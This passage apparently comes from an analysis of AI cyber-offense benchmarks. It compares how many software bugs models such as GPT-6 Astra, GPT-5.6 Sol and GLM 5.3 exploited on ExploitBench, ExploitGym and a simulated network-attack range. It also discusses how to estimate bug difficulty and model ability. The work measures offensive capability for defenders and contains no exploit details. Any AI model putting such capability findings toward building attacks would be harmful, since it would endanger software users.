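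GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% corresponds to about 368 bugs. Agents had exploited 239 by the end of May's experiments, including the six-hour runs, so at least about 129 of GPT-6 Astra's successes were new. A difficulty model fitted to May's main runs would have given all of these new bugs the same difficulty, so it couldn't have predicted which ones agents would exploit first. It would predict that GPT-6 Astra should exploit nearly all of the 190 bugs that agents exploited in the main runs, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI reports only the total.

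GPT-6 Astra got full marks on every bug in ExploitBench, so its results can't show whether the bugs that were hard for Mythos Preview are still harder than the rest. Bug-by-bug results from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would be more useful, since neither has got full marks on every bug.

Apparent progress also varies widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym is about 0.5 logits, or 1.3 if half of the tasks are impossible. The lead was much larger on AISI's hardest simulated company network, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Attacking a network requires more than writing exploits, so ability estimated on ExploitGym may not transfer to network attacks.

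Estimates of a model's ability can go out of date quickly. In May, GLM-5.1 exploited only four bugs in ExploitGym. In November, Epoch AI reported that its successor, GLM 5.3, had turned Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the fixes. These fixes were new, so GLM 5.3 is unlikely to have memorized exploits for them. Part of the difference is budget, since GLM-5.1's attempts cost about $6 each and GLM 5.3's work cost roughly $1,000 per Firefox release. A release can also contain several fixes, so success on a release isn't the same as success on a particular bug. Even so, a defender relying on the May results would have badly underestimated what freely available models could do by the end of the year.

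An evaluator could update the May estimates by running a new model on bugs of known difficulty. Testing the model on about 100 bugs that it has an even chance of exploiting would measure its ability to within roughly 0.4 logits. Few of the bugs that May's agents exploited are likely to be that hard for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator would need results from models of intermediate ability, such as Claude Opus 5, to rank the harder bugs and place them on the same scale as the easier ones.
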